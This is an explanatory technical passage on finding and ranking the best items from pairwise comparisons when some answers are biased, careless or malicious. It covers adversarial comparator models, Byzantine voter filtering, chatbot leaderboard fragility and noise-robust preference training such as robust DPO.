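Suppose three items have scores 0, 1 and 2. The adversary declares that 0 beats 1 and that 1 beats 2. It can't change the result between 0 and 2, which are more than 1 apart, so 2 beats 0. Each item has one win and one loss, so the answers don't distinguish them. Any method may therefore return the item with score 0, which is 2 below the best. A random pick returns that item a third of the time, although on average it is only 1 below the best. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the adversary can repeat its answers.

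*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) extends the example to longer lists. Suppose one item scores 2, 50 items score 1 and 50 score 0. The adversary makes the best item lose to every item that scores 1, and arranges the other close calls so that all 101 items win exactly half their comparisons. Any method then returns an item with score 0 about half the time. Guaranteeing an item that scores less than 1 below the best is even harder. If one item scores 1 and the other 100 score 0, the adversary can again make all the items look alike, and any method misses the best item 99% of the time.

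A full round-robin, which compares every pair once and picks the item with the most wins, always returns an item whose score is within 2 of the highest. To prove this, let x be the highest score and suppose another item has a score y below x − 2. That item can only beat items that score at most y + 1, because it would lose to any item with a higher score. Since y + 1 is below x − 1, the best item beats all the items that the lower-scoring item beats. It also beats the lower-scoring item, so it has at least one more win, and the lower-scoring item can't finish first.

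The same argument applies to any two items more than 2 apart, so ranking all the items by wins never puts such a pair in the wrong order. In the example with weights, the winner of a round-robin weighs at least 1/1.05² (about 91%) as much as the heaviest object. The drawback is that a round-robin of 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons.

### Cheaper ways to find a good item

Sequential elimination compares the current winner with one new item at a time, which takes only n − 1 comparisons. If the items arrive with scores 99, 98 and so on down to 0, an adversary that always favours the lower item makes the worst one win.

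Shuffling the items reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Acharya and colleagues construct lists in which each score is much more common than the next one up. With 65,536 items, one scores 4, 15 score 3, 240 score 2, 3,840 score 1 and 61,440 score 0. In a random order, an item scoring 3 usually arrives after the one scoring 4, an item scoring 2 after the last one scoring 3, and so on, so the current winner's score falls one step at a time. Sequential elimination returns an item with score 0 at least 75% of the time. On longer lists of this kind, the error grows in proportion to log n/log log n.

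A knock-out tournament pairs the items at random, keeps the winners and repeats. The best remaining score can drop by at most 1 per round, so the error is at most log₂ n, or about 10 for 1,000 items. Acharya and colleagues improve on this by copying a random sample of the remaining items into a reserve before each round, then running a round-robin among the reserve and the items left after the last round.

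The proof has two cases, depending on how common the items within 1 of the best are. If they make up a large share of the list in some round, the reserve almost certainly contains one. If they are rare in every round, the best item is probably never compared with one, so it survives. Either way, the final group probably contains an item within 1 of the best, and the round-robin picks an item at most 2 worse than that. The result is therefore within 3 of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

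Quick-select picks a random item, called the pivot, compares it with all the others and keeps only those that beat it. It repeats this until one item is left or nothing beats the pivot. The result is always within 2 of the best item. A pivot can eliminate the best item only if it is within 1 of the best, and every item that survives that round has beaten the pivot, so it is at most 1 below the pivot.

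The number of comparisons needed depends on when the adversary has to choose its answers. A non-adaptive adversary knows the scores and the method but must fix the answer for every pair before the first question. Across all pairs, the average item loses to half the others, so keeping only the items that beat a random pivot leaves about half the list. Quick-select therefore needs fewer than 2n comparisons on average for n items, or just under 200 for 100 items.

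An adaptive adversary can wait to see which item is the pivot. If all the items have equal scores, it can make the pivot lose every comparison. Each round then removes only the pivot, so quick-select compares all 4,950 pairs.

A fixed taste for long answers is non-adaptive, since which answer is longer doesn't depend on the earlier questions. An annotator whose standards shift with each pair they see is closer to the adaptive case. Acharya and colleagues' main application, finding which of n candidate probability distributions is closest to some data, is also non-adaptive and involves no human judges. A standard test reliably picks the closer of two candidates only if the other is more than three times as far away. This factor of three counts as 1 on a logarithmic scale, so "within 2" means at most nine times as far away as the best candidate. The data determine every test result in advance,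 so quick-select gives this guarantee without testing every pair.

To get within 2 cheaply against an adaptive adversary as well, Acharya and colleagues combine quick-select with random matches. For δ = 0.05, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a random pivot, keep the items that beat it, and repeat this 38 times.
2. If at least a third of the items have gone, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, pair the remaining items at random 144 times. Keep those that win more than three quarters of their matches, or the one with the most wins if none does, and return to step 1. Later stages use more matches.

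On average, items win half their matches, so at most two thirds of them can win more than three quarters. The list therefore shrinks by at least a third per stage, whatever the adversary does. When the method reaches step 3, if more than an eighth of the remaining items are within 1 of the best, one of the 38 pivots was very probably among them, and every item that survived that pivot is within 2 of the best. Otherwise, the best item beats a random opponent at least seven eighths of the time and very probably stays in the list. The method uses at most 177 n log₂(1/δ) comparisons in total.

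The table gives the limits that the proofs establish, with δ = 0.05 for the two methods that can fail.

| Method | Distance from the best | Comparisons, 100 items | Comparisons, 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round-robin | Within 2 | 4,950 | 500 billion |
| Sequential elimination | Can grow with n | 99 | 1 million |
| Knock-out with a reserve | Within 3, 95% of the time | 4,950 | 290 million |
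| Quick-select, non-adaptive adversary | Within 2 | Under 200 on average | Under 2 million on average |
| Quick-select, adaptive adversary | Within 2 | 4,950 | 500 billion |
| Combination | Within 2, 95% of the time | 76,500 | 765 million |

With 100 items, the reserve would have to be larger than the list, so the knock-out method becomes a round-robin. The limit for the combination is lower than the number of comparisons in a round-robin only when there are more than about 1,500 items. For a short list and a fixed bias, quick-select is clearly the best choice in the table.

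### Why random choices help

Ajtai and colleagues also found a method that uses no randomness. It holds a round-robin among about √n items, compares the winner with every remaining item, drops the items that lose, and repeats. When about √n items remain, it holds a final round-robin. The method gets within 2 against either adversary and uses at most 2n^{3/2} comparisons, which is 2,000 for 100 items. It is therefore a better choice than the combination for a short list with an adaptive adversary.

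For long lists, however, they prove that any method without random choices needs at least on the order of n^{4/3} comparisons to get within 2. A is certain to be at most 2 below C only if A beat C, or A beat some B that beat C. The winner of a comparison can be up to 1 below the loser, so a longer chain of wins would allow a gap of more than 2. The method must therefore return an item that has a chain of at most two wins to every other item.

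The adversary always favours whichever item has fewer wins so far, so an item needs many comparisons to collect many wins, and building these chains takes many comparisons too. After the last question, the adversary gives the returned item a score of 0 and every other item a score equal to the length of the shortest chain leading to it. These scores fit all the answers, and an item whose shortest chain is three wins long is 3 better than the one returned.

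Real items have their scores before anyone asks about them, but against a method without random choices, the adversary gains nothing by choosing the scores last. Such a method always asks the same questions when it gets the same answers, so the adversary can work through the whole run in advance and set the scores accordingly.

Random choices prevent this. An adaptive adversary can still react to each question, but it must set the scores without knowing which items the method will sample. The scores determine how common the near-best items are, and the proofs for the knock-out method and the combination rely on that. A method that makes random choices can get within 2, with any chosen probability below 1, using a number of comparisons proportional to n, whereas the same budget without random choices leaves an error that grows with n, although only as slowly as log log n.

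### Sorting the whole list

For sorting, "within 2" means that any two items in the wrong order differ by at most 2. Quicksort meets this standard against both adversaries. If a lower item ends up above a higher one, some pivot must have lost to the lower item and beaten the higher one, which is impossible if the two items differ by more than 2.

A non-adaptive adversary can't make quicksort slower on average than it is with error-free answers, because the adversary's interference only makes the splits more even, but an adaptive adversary can force quicksort to compare every pair, as with quick-select.

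*Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives a randomised method that sorts within 4 against an adaptive adversary. It fails with probability below 1/n² and takes on the order of n log² n comparisons, while any sorting method needs at least on the order of n log n. A method without random choices would need at least on the order of n^{9/8} comparisons for the same accuracy.

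Trevisan's method first tries many random pivots to find one that leaves at least an eighth of the list on each side. If every split is too uneven, a large part of the list is probably clustered within one threshold near one end, since the adversary can produce very uneven splits only with close calls. The method then compares each item with a small random sample, which contains many items from this cluster, and splits the list by the number of wins. Items more than one threshold below the cluster lose to all of it, and items more than one threshold above beat all of it, so only items near the cluster can land on the wrong side. If one side is still too small, the method moves items over from the other side in small sorted batches. Finally, it sorts each side the same way.

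With the constants in the proof, the first step would try over 2,000 pivots on a list of 1,000 items, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The guarantee also allows large errors in rank when scores are close together. Trevisan proves that the item in each position has a score within the permitted error of the score that belongs there. If neighbouring scores are 0.1 apart, an error of 4 allows an item to be 40 places from its true rank, and even a full round-robin allows 20.

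### Asking in a few large batches

Quick-select needs all the answers about one pivot before it can choose the next. With 1,000 items and no close calls, it takes about seven rounds on average, or about a week if annotators take a day to answer each batch. *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection* (Gopi, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) studies how many comparisons it takes to find a good item when the number of rounds is limited.

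A method that asks all its questions in one round has to ask about essentially every pair. Any two items might each beat all the others, and then only a direct comparison shows which of them is better.

With two rounds, the method can split n items into n^{2/3} groups of n^{1/3}, hold a round-robin in each group, and then hold another among the winners. For 1,000 items, that is 100 groups of ten. The groups take 4,500 comparisons and the final takes 4,950, for a total of 9,450, while a single round-robin among all the items would take 499,500. Each round can lose 2, so the final winner is within 4 of the best item. Three rounds, with 250 groups of four, then 50 groups of five, then a final among 50, take only 3,225 comparisons, but the winner is only guaranteed to be within 6.

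Gopi and colleagues prevent the error from growing with the number of rounds by adding a random sample of the original items to the final, much like the reserve in the knock-out method. With t rounds, their method gets within 3 at least 90% of the time and takes on the order of

$$t\,n^{\,1+1/(2^t-1)}$$

comparisons. The exponent is 2 for one round, 1.33 for two, 1.14 for three and 1.07 for four. About log log n rounds bring the total close to n.

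They also prove that these exponents are the best possible, even against a non-adaptive adversary and even if the method is allowed to return an item much further from the best. In the proof for two rounds, the adversary hides the best two items in a group of n^{2/3} items that beat everything outside it, and answers at random about most pairs inside. The first round can reveal which items are in the group, but the second must still check on the order of n^{4/3} pairs inside it. Without an adversary, three rounds are enough to find the maximum with close to n comparisons, so extra rounds are more valuable when close calls are unreliable.

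Sorting in rounds is harder. Trevisan gives a method that sorts to within 2d thresholds in d rounds, using n^{1+2/√d} · d comparisons. For 1,000 items and nine rounds, that is 900,000 comparisons and an error of up to 18 thresholds. Comparing all 499,500 pairs in one round takes fewer comparisons and gives a smaller error. Another version has a better exponent for large d, but also a very large constant. For finding an item of a given rank, such as the median, Trevisan gives a method whose error doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it can be as large as 202 thresholds.

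### When clear cases go wrong

All these guarantees assume that people always answer correctly when two scores differ by more than 1. The repeat test described earlier suggests that real annotators also make mistakes on clear pairs, and a single mistake can make quick-select eliminate the best item. In a list of 100 items with no close calls, the best item is compared with about four other pivots on average. If 5% of answers are wrong, these comparisons alone eliminate it about 19% of the time.

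If the slips are independent and not shared by all annotators, asking about each pair several times solves this problem. At a 5% error rate, the majority of seven answers is wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so quick-select's roughly 200 comparisons would probably all be right on clear pairs. The majority may still be wrong on close pairs, but the model allows for that. Seven answers per comparison makes about 1,400 in total, still far fewer than the 4,950 in a round-robin.

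A sharp threshold also fits a gradual curve poorly. Under Bradley-Terry, people choose the better item 99% of the time only when the gap in latent score is at least 4.6. If the threshold is set there, "within 2" means within 9.2 in latent score, and the best item could beat the one returned 99.99% of the time. When errors are random, methods for random noise give much stronger guarantees, so the threshold model is useful mainly when a bias of unknown direction might decide the close calls.

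The model also assumes that how hard a pair is to compare depends only on the gap between its scores. But an answer full of medical jargon may be hard to compare even with answers that are far better or worse. *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) allows for this by letting some items be "bad", meaning that any comparison involving them can have an arbitrary result. All other comparisons in its model are correct, so any cycle of three items must contain a bad one, and the method can use these cycles to search for bad items. In the threshold model, a cycle may consist entirely of ordinary items with close scores, as in the earlier example with 0, 1 and 2.

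Other models limit the number of false answers but allow them on any pair, clear or close. *Robust Max Selection* (2024) cites a result that (k + 1)n − 1 comparisons are enough to find the exact maximum of n items if at most k answers are lies. With 100 items and up to five lies, that is 599 comparisons. A bias that reverses hundreds of close pairs would far exceed such a limit, whereas the threshold model allows any number of false answers, but only on close calls.

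## What if some of the people answering are malicious?

The adversary in the last section could decide only comparisons between close items, but a person who wants a particular item to win can lie about any pair. The defence depends on whether the system knows who gave each answer and whether the people giving false answers work together.

### Estimating each person's reliability

Careless annotators who err independently are the easiest case. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Chen, Bennett and colleagues, adds a reliability $\rho_a$ for each annotator a to the Bradley-Terry model:

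$$P(a \text{ picks } i \text{ over } j) = \rho_a\,\sigma(w_i-w_j) + (1-\rho_a)\,\sigma(w_j-w_i).$$

An annotator with a reliability of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with ½ answers at random, and one with 0 reverses every answer. The system estimates the items' scores and the annotators' reliabilities together. Annotators who often contradict the current scores get a lower reliability, so their answers count for less in the next estimate. Other models give each annotator a noise scale instead, so that careless annotators err mostly on close pairs.

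Reliability can be estimated without knowing any right answers. If annotators 1 and 2 make independent errors at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they agree on a share

$$A_{12} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)$$

of pairs. Suppose Ann and Ben agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with Cal 58% of the time. The only error rates below one half that fit these figures are 10% for Ann and Ben and 40% for Cal. The best weight for an answer is ln((1−p)/p), which is 2.2 for Ann and 0.41 for Cal, so Ann outweighs five people like Cal.

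The same agreement rates would arise if Ann and Ben were wrong 90% of the time and Cal 60%. So the system has to assume that people are mostly right, or check a few answers. It also needs to know which answers came from the same person. Arena is a website where people compare chatbots. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public voting data doesn't identify voters, and that one person may have voted several times. Outsiders therefore can't estimate a voter's reliability from that data.

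### Why collusion defeats these models

Suppose six honest annotators each err independently on 20% of pairs. Four colluders answer correctly on 95% of pairs and give the same false answer on the other 5%. Even with everyone's exact overall accuracy, the system gives each colluder a weight of 2.9 and each honest annotator a weight of 1.4. The colluders' total weight is 11.8 and the honest annotators' is 8.3, so the colluders' answer wins on every pair they lie about, even when all six honest annotators disagree.

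A simple majority vote would do better, since the six honest people outvote the four colluders whenever all six are right. Weighting the votes does worse because it counts four coordinated answers as four independent pieces of evidence. More data doesn't help, because the colluders really are highly accurate on the other pairs.

### Rank Centrality

Rank Centrality, a method by Negahban, Oh and Shah, turns comparisons into scores by means of a random walk. The walk starts at any item and repeats two steps:

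1. Pick one of the current item's opponents at random.
2. Move to that opponent with a probability equal to the share of comparisons it won against the current item. Otherwise stay.

The walk spends more time at items that win often, especially against other strong items. If the answers follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the share of time at item i is proportional to $e^{w_i}$. This is because the walk then moves between any two items equally often in both directions:

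$$e^{w_i}\cdot\frac{e^{w_j}}{e^{w_i}+e^{w_j}} = e^{w_j}\cdot\frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_i}+e^{w_j}}.$$

For items with latent scores 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. With honest voters and a suitable set of randomly chosen pairs, the error shrinks towards zero as each pair gets more answers.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) proves that this fails when a constant share of voters is malicious. Computer scientists call participants "Byzantine" if they may behave in any way at all, including acting together. The proof only needs the malicious voters to always pick the worse item. If 10% of voters do this in the example with three items, the shares become 56%, 29% and 15%, and collecting more answers only increases the statistical confidence in these wrong values. Even fewer malicious voters can reverse the order of a close pair. When two items are 0.1 apart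 in latent score, the better one wins 52.5% of honest votes, but less than half of all votes once 5% of voters always oppose it.

With 10% malicious voters, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.04% of the size of the true scores, measured as walk shares. The simulations are more worrying, because when about 30% of voters picked the worse item every time, Rank Centrality's order had almost no correlation with the true one.

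### Filtering votes before ranking

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious votes and then runs Rank Centrality on the rest. For each item, it has a random group of voters compare that item with all its chosen opponents. Honest voters differ by chance, but their vote totals stay fairly close together. If honest voters are a majority, the median total is close to theirs, so the algorithm can search for groups of voters whose totals are far from the median.

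Counting wins alone doesn't catch every colluder. Suppose an item is equal to all ten of its opponents, so an honest voter picks it about five times. A colluder who always picks it against the first five opponents and never against the last five also gives it five wins. For every way of dividing the opponents into two sets, the filter therefore adds the item's wins against one set to its losses against the other. When the sets are the first five and the last five, the colluder's total is ten, while honest totals are still around five. If too many voters' totals are far from the median for any division, the filter removes those voters' answers about that item, but it can still use their answers about other items.

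Checking all 1,024 divisions of ten opponents is easy, but 20 opponents have over a million divisions. Datar and colleagues' faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately, which keeps the running time proportional to n² for n items.

The guarantee requires the malicious share η to be below one half by some margin. If each item has about D opponents and each pair gets m answers, where D is at least of order ln n, the relative error is at most of order

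$$\max\left(\frac{D}{m},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{D}}\right)$$

with high probability. This goes to zero as D grows and m grows faster. The number of answers needed rises steeply as η approaches one half. The proof requires m to be at least 28D when 10% of voters are malicious and 450D when 40% are, so with 20 opponents per item, the requirement is 560 or 9,000 voters per pair.

Datar and colleagues prove that if half the voters are malicious, no algorithm can succeed more than half the time for every possible set of scores. Their proof supposes that half the voters honestly follow one set of scores and the rest imitate honest people with a different set. Swapping the roles produces the same data, so any algorithm gives the same result in both cases, and that result can't be close to both sets.

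The constants make the guarantee useless for real lists. Even if all items are equally good, the error bound, with its constant of 480, falls below 100% only when each item has about five million opponents. The thresholds in the proof are also so conservative that the fast version's filter would never remove anyone if the list had fewer than about 10²¹ items.

Datar and colleagues therefore loosened the thresholds for their experiments. With 200 items and 100 answers per pair, they simulated four kinds of malicious voting, including following a fixed random order and always picking the worse item. The fixed order hurt the filtered method most, but the method still had about half the error of plain Rank Centrality. They also added simulated liars to real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. Filtering reduced the error in most cases, but improved the final ranking only slightly because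 five of the sushis were nearly tied.

These results suggest that the filter is useful against simple forms of malice. They don't show how the loosened version would perform against colluders who know the thresholds and stay just inside them.

### When whole pairs are corrupted

Datar and colleagues assign voters to pairs at random, so malicious votes are spread over all pairs. An adversary may instead control every answer about certain pairs. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*. They represent the data as a comparison graph, with a point for each item and a line for each compared pair. The adversary can add or delete lines, or change the results on existing ones.

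In their example, five items have strengths $e^{w_i}$ in the ratio 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. People compare seven pairs, three of which link the first two items to the rest. By changing the results on these three pairs alone, the adversary makes the results for all seven pairs fit strengths in the ratio 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The first item, which is really the weakest, now ranks second, and the second item ranks first. The false results are consistent with each other because the adversary has only added 1.25 to the latent scores $w_i$ of the first two items relative to the others.

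Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers per pair, the true scores are recoverable if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, the honest pairs linking the groups outnumber the corrupted ones. The overall share of corrupted pairs is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Suppose people compare every pair within two groups of 50 slogans, but only ten pairs between the groups. An adversary who controls five of those ten pairs, 0.2% of the total, can make it impossible to tell how the two groups compare.

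Choosing the pairs at random avoids such weak links. On a large enough random graph, recovery is possible if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's pairs, and can fail if it corrupts more. The threshold is a quarter because, when the items are split into two halves, about half of each item's pairs cross between them. Corrupting half of those crossing pairs, a quarter of the total, removes the honest majority among them.

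This limit is lower than the one half in Datar and colleagues' setting because the adversary can corrupt entire pairs. If one malicious answer counts as corrupting a pair, a small share of malicious voters can affect many pairs. With ten random voters per pair and 5% of voters malicious, about 40% of pairs contain at least one malicious vote. Treating those pairs as entirely corrupted would discard many honest votes.

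Agarwal and colleagues look for corrupted pairs by checking for cycles of comparisons with inconsistent results. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A should be 2 above C, so a tie between A and C means at least one of the three results is wrong. Their algorithm gives every pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1, chosen so that the values in each inconsistent cycle total at least 1 while the total for each item stays low. It then removes the pairs with the highest values and fits scores to the rest.

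The algorithm's guarantee covers far less corruption than the theoretical limit of a quarter. It allows about 0.8% of each item's pairs to be corrupted if every pair has been compared, and about 0.35% if there are 1,000 items with 20 opponents each. In simulations with 50 items, the algorithm did much better than its guarantee. When the honest pairs had exact results, its error stayed flat from 5% corruption until there was too much for the filter to handle, while the errors of two standard methods grew steadily.

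The method may also treat honest disagreement as corruption. When groups of people want different things, majority preferences can form a cycle, and the filter would then flag at least one of those honest results as suspicious.

### Learning while someone lies

An online system can't wait for all the answers before filtering them. The contextual dueling bandit extends the dueling bandits described earlier to options with features. In each round, the system receives a new situation, such as a reader and today's articles, and shows two options. The reward is a weighted sum of d features. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an adversary who sees both options and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse it. The adversary can reverse at most C answers in T rounds.

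They prove that any algorithm can be made to suffer regret of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa},$$

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from noisy but honest answers. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The second term is the cost of the lies. If lies are a fixed share of all answers, that term grows in proportion to T and the average loss may never disappear.

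For example, with ten features and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000. The lies cost as much as ordinary learning once C reaches 1,000, only 0.1% of the answers. (This leaves out κ, constants and logarithms.)

A simple case shows why C is multiplied by d. Suppose there are d options and only one is better than the rest. Whenever the system tests the best option, the adversary reverses enough answers to make it look no better than the others, until the C lies run out. The system doesn't know which option the adversary is disguising, so it has to test each one about C times.

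Di and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It fits the feature weights by maximum likelihood, as in the earlier section on features, but gives each answer the weight

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha}{u}\right),$$

where u measures the system's uncertainty about the difference between the two options when it asked. An answer about an unfamiliar pair moves the estimate most, so a lie does the most harm there. With d = 10, C = 1,000 and κ = 0.105, α is about 0.01. An answer with an uncertainty of 0.1 then gets a weight of 0.1, while one with an uncertainty below 0.01 counts in full. This choice of α keeps the combined effect of all C lies about as small as the ordinary error from noise. Honest answers about unfamiliar pairs lose weight too, so the system has to ask more questions to learn the same amount.

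The algorithm then chooses the pair of options with the highest score, which is the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus ensures that the algorithm keeps testing options with little data.

The system has to choose in advance how many lies to tolerate, $\bar C$. The regret is of order $(d\sqrt T + d\bar C)/\kappa$ if there are fewer lies than this, but the guarantee no longer holds if there are more. Setting $\bar C$ to $\sqrt T$ is a reasonable default because it leaves the order of the regret unchanged when everyone is honest.

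One-sided pairs weaken the guarantee further. Under Bradley-Terry, κ is the same quantity as γ in the earlier error bound, so it shrinks quickly as the range of rewards widens. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm for the logistic curve that removes κ from the √T term. The term for lies still contains κ, because the adversary can wait for pairs where a lie is most misleading.

An adversary who has to act before seeing which pair the system chooses is easier to handle. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) give an algorithm for a fixed list of items in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* that works even when the amount of corruption is unknown. Di and colleagues cite a later method by Saha and Gaillard in which C lies add only about C to the regret in that setting, however long the list is.

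### How few votes decide a chatbot leaderboard

Public chatbot leaderboards are a practical test of these ideas. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top model. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough, and removing three changed the top five.

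*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the test on much of the same data and also counted how many votes would have to be reversed.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
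| Chatbot Arena, language model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Both studies used a fast approximation to pick the votes, then refitted the ranking to confirm that the top place had changed. The approximation can miss smaller sets of votes, so each count is an upper limit on the true minimum. This also explains why the counts differ.

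In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit because they are very improbable under the fitted scores. Nothing suggests that these votes were malicious.

These numbers mainly reflect how close the top two models were to a tie. The basketball result is similar, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots or their voters. In these studies, the researchers also used the full data to choose the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved.

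They also tested a stricter standard, under which two models count as having swapped places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this standard took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of reversed votes needed rose from 1 to 12. Reporting near-ties as ties would therefore make leaderboards much harder to change, although 12 votes out of 57,477 is still very few.

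MT-bench needed the largest share of its votes removed, 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain this. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so larger gaps between them could be the reason.

Someone trying to manipulate a live leaderboard can add votes but can't delete other people's. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), as reported by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred added votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top ranks. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation offline on about 100,000 votes. Gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the total, and with about 10% some models rose by as many as 20 places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, so manipulating a leaderboard with five million votes would take about 50 times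 as many.

Careless votes can also change the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verifying voters and looking for people whose votes consistently help one model. Unlike outsiders, a leaderboard's operator can link votes to accounts and could apply a filter like the one Datar and colleagues propose. But manipulation is still hard to detect if many people share the work or cast mostly honest votes, as the colluders in the earlier example did.

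### What a few verified answers can restore

The proof that honest voters must be a majority assumes that the system has only the votes. If half the voters support one ranking and half support another, the system only needs to find out which group is honest. One answer known to be correct is enough, if it concerns a pair on which the rankings disagree. If trusted annotators err 16% of the time, the sequential test described earlier needs about three of their answers for 95% confidence, whereas ranking 100 items using trusted annotators alone would take about 2,200.

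This also works when honest people are a minority. Suppose they make up at least a fifth of the voters, and each voter clearly supports one ranking. Then at most five rankings can have the support of a fifth of the voters, and the honest ranking is among them. Each verified answer about a pair that the remaining rankings order differently rules out at least one of them, so four verified answers are enough to find the honest ranking.

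More answers may be needed when the false scores change only the probabilities. In Agarwal and colleagues' example with five items, the first item beats the third 33% of the time under the true scores and 64% under the false ones. Telling these two probabilities apart with 95% confidence takes about 15 trusted answers on that pair.

The calculations assume that malicious voters form recognisable groups, but the four colluders in the earlier example don't. They lie on only 5% of pairs, so checking 20 random pairs misses all their lies 36% of the time. A 95% chance of catching at least one lie requires 59 checks. The checks must also look like ordinary questions, because colluders who recognise a check can answer it honestly and lie elsewhere.

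A trusted annotator can easily check a comparison that has a factual answer, such as which of two drug doses is safe, but can only give an opinion on which of two poems is better. Using a trusted minority to choose between two groups of voters on a matter of taste means adopting the minority's taste, even if everyone in the rejected group answered honestly.

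## How can language-model training tolerate wrong preference labels?

Datasets for training chatbots usually have one label per pair and often don't record who gave it. Developers then can't take a majority vote or filter out a dishonest annotator, but they can change how the training loss treats each label. *RE-PO* attributes wrong labels in large datasets to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and low-effort or adversarial answers, and no single correction suits all of these causes.

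### What a flipped label does to the loss

Reward-model training and DPO apply the same loss to each pair. If g is the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the other answer, the loss is

$$L(g) = -\log\sigma(g),$$

and each training step widens the gap g with a pull proportional to 1 − σ(g), the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice.

Suppose the model correctly scores one answer 4 points higher than another. Under the logistic loss, a correct label then has a loss of 0.02 and a gradient of magnitude 0.018 with respect to the score difference. A flipped label has a loss of 4.02 and a gradient of magnitude 0.982 in the wrong direction, so about 55 correct labels are needed to offset it. Wrong labels therefore have the largest gradients on the pairs that the model has learned best.

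Flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones. If people prefer an answer with probability q and each label is flipped with probability p, the answer wins in the dataset with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). At p = 0.2, a 99% preference appears as 79%, and the fitted gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35. A 73% preference appears as 64%, and the gap falls only from 1 to 0.57.

When some labels are flipped, a reward model that adds up features can still rank its training pairs correctly but get other pairs wrong. Suppose each correct fact adds 0.5 to an answer's true reward and a dangerous drug dose subtracts 4.6. Some training pairs differ only by two facts, and others only in the dose. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the model assigns 1.7 to six extra facts and 1.35 to a safe dose. It then scores a dangerous answer with six extra facts above a safe answer without them, although the safe answer's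 true reward is higher by 1.6.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in the flip rate could lower a chatbot's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the chatbot's answers to a comparison model's.

### The corrected loss of robust DPO

If the flip rate p is known and the same for every pair, the loss can be adjusted so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

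$$\hat L(g) = \frac{(1-p)\,L(g) - p\,L(-g)}{1-2p},$$

where L(−g) is the loss on the reversed label. To check that this works, let a be the ordinary loss on the true label and b the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − p and flipped with probability p, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-p)\big[(1-p)a-pb\big]+p\big[(1-p)b-pa\big]}{1-2p}=\frac{(1-p)^2-p^2}{1-2p}\,a=a.$$

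When a fifth of labels are flipped (p = 0.2), the recorded label has a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. If the model scores the better answer 1 higher, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a true label and 1.65 for a flipped one. The average corrected loss is therefore 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.31, which is the ordinary loss on the true label.

The correction adds the same amount to the pull of every label, even suspicious ones. Since L(−g) = L(g) + g, the corrected loss equals L(g) − pg/(1 − 2p), so the added pull is p/(1 − 2p), or 0.33 at p = 0.2. Correct labels still have the larger total pull because they outnumber wrong ones. If people always prefer one answer and the model gives it 98%, each correct label pulls toward that answer with a strength of 0.35, and each flipped label pulls away from it with a strength of 1.31. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these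 leave a net pull of 0.02 toward the answer, the same as with clean data.

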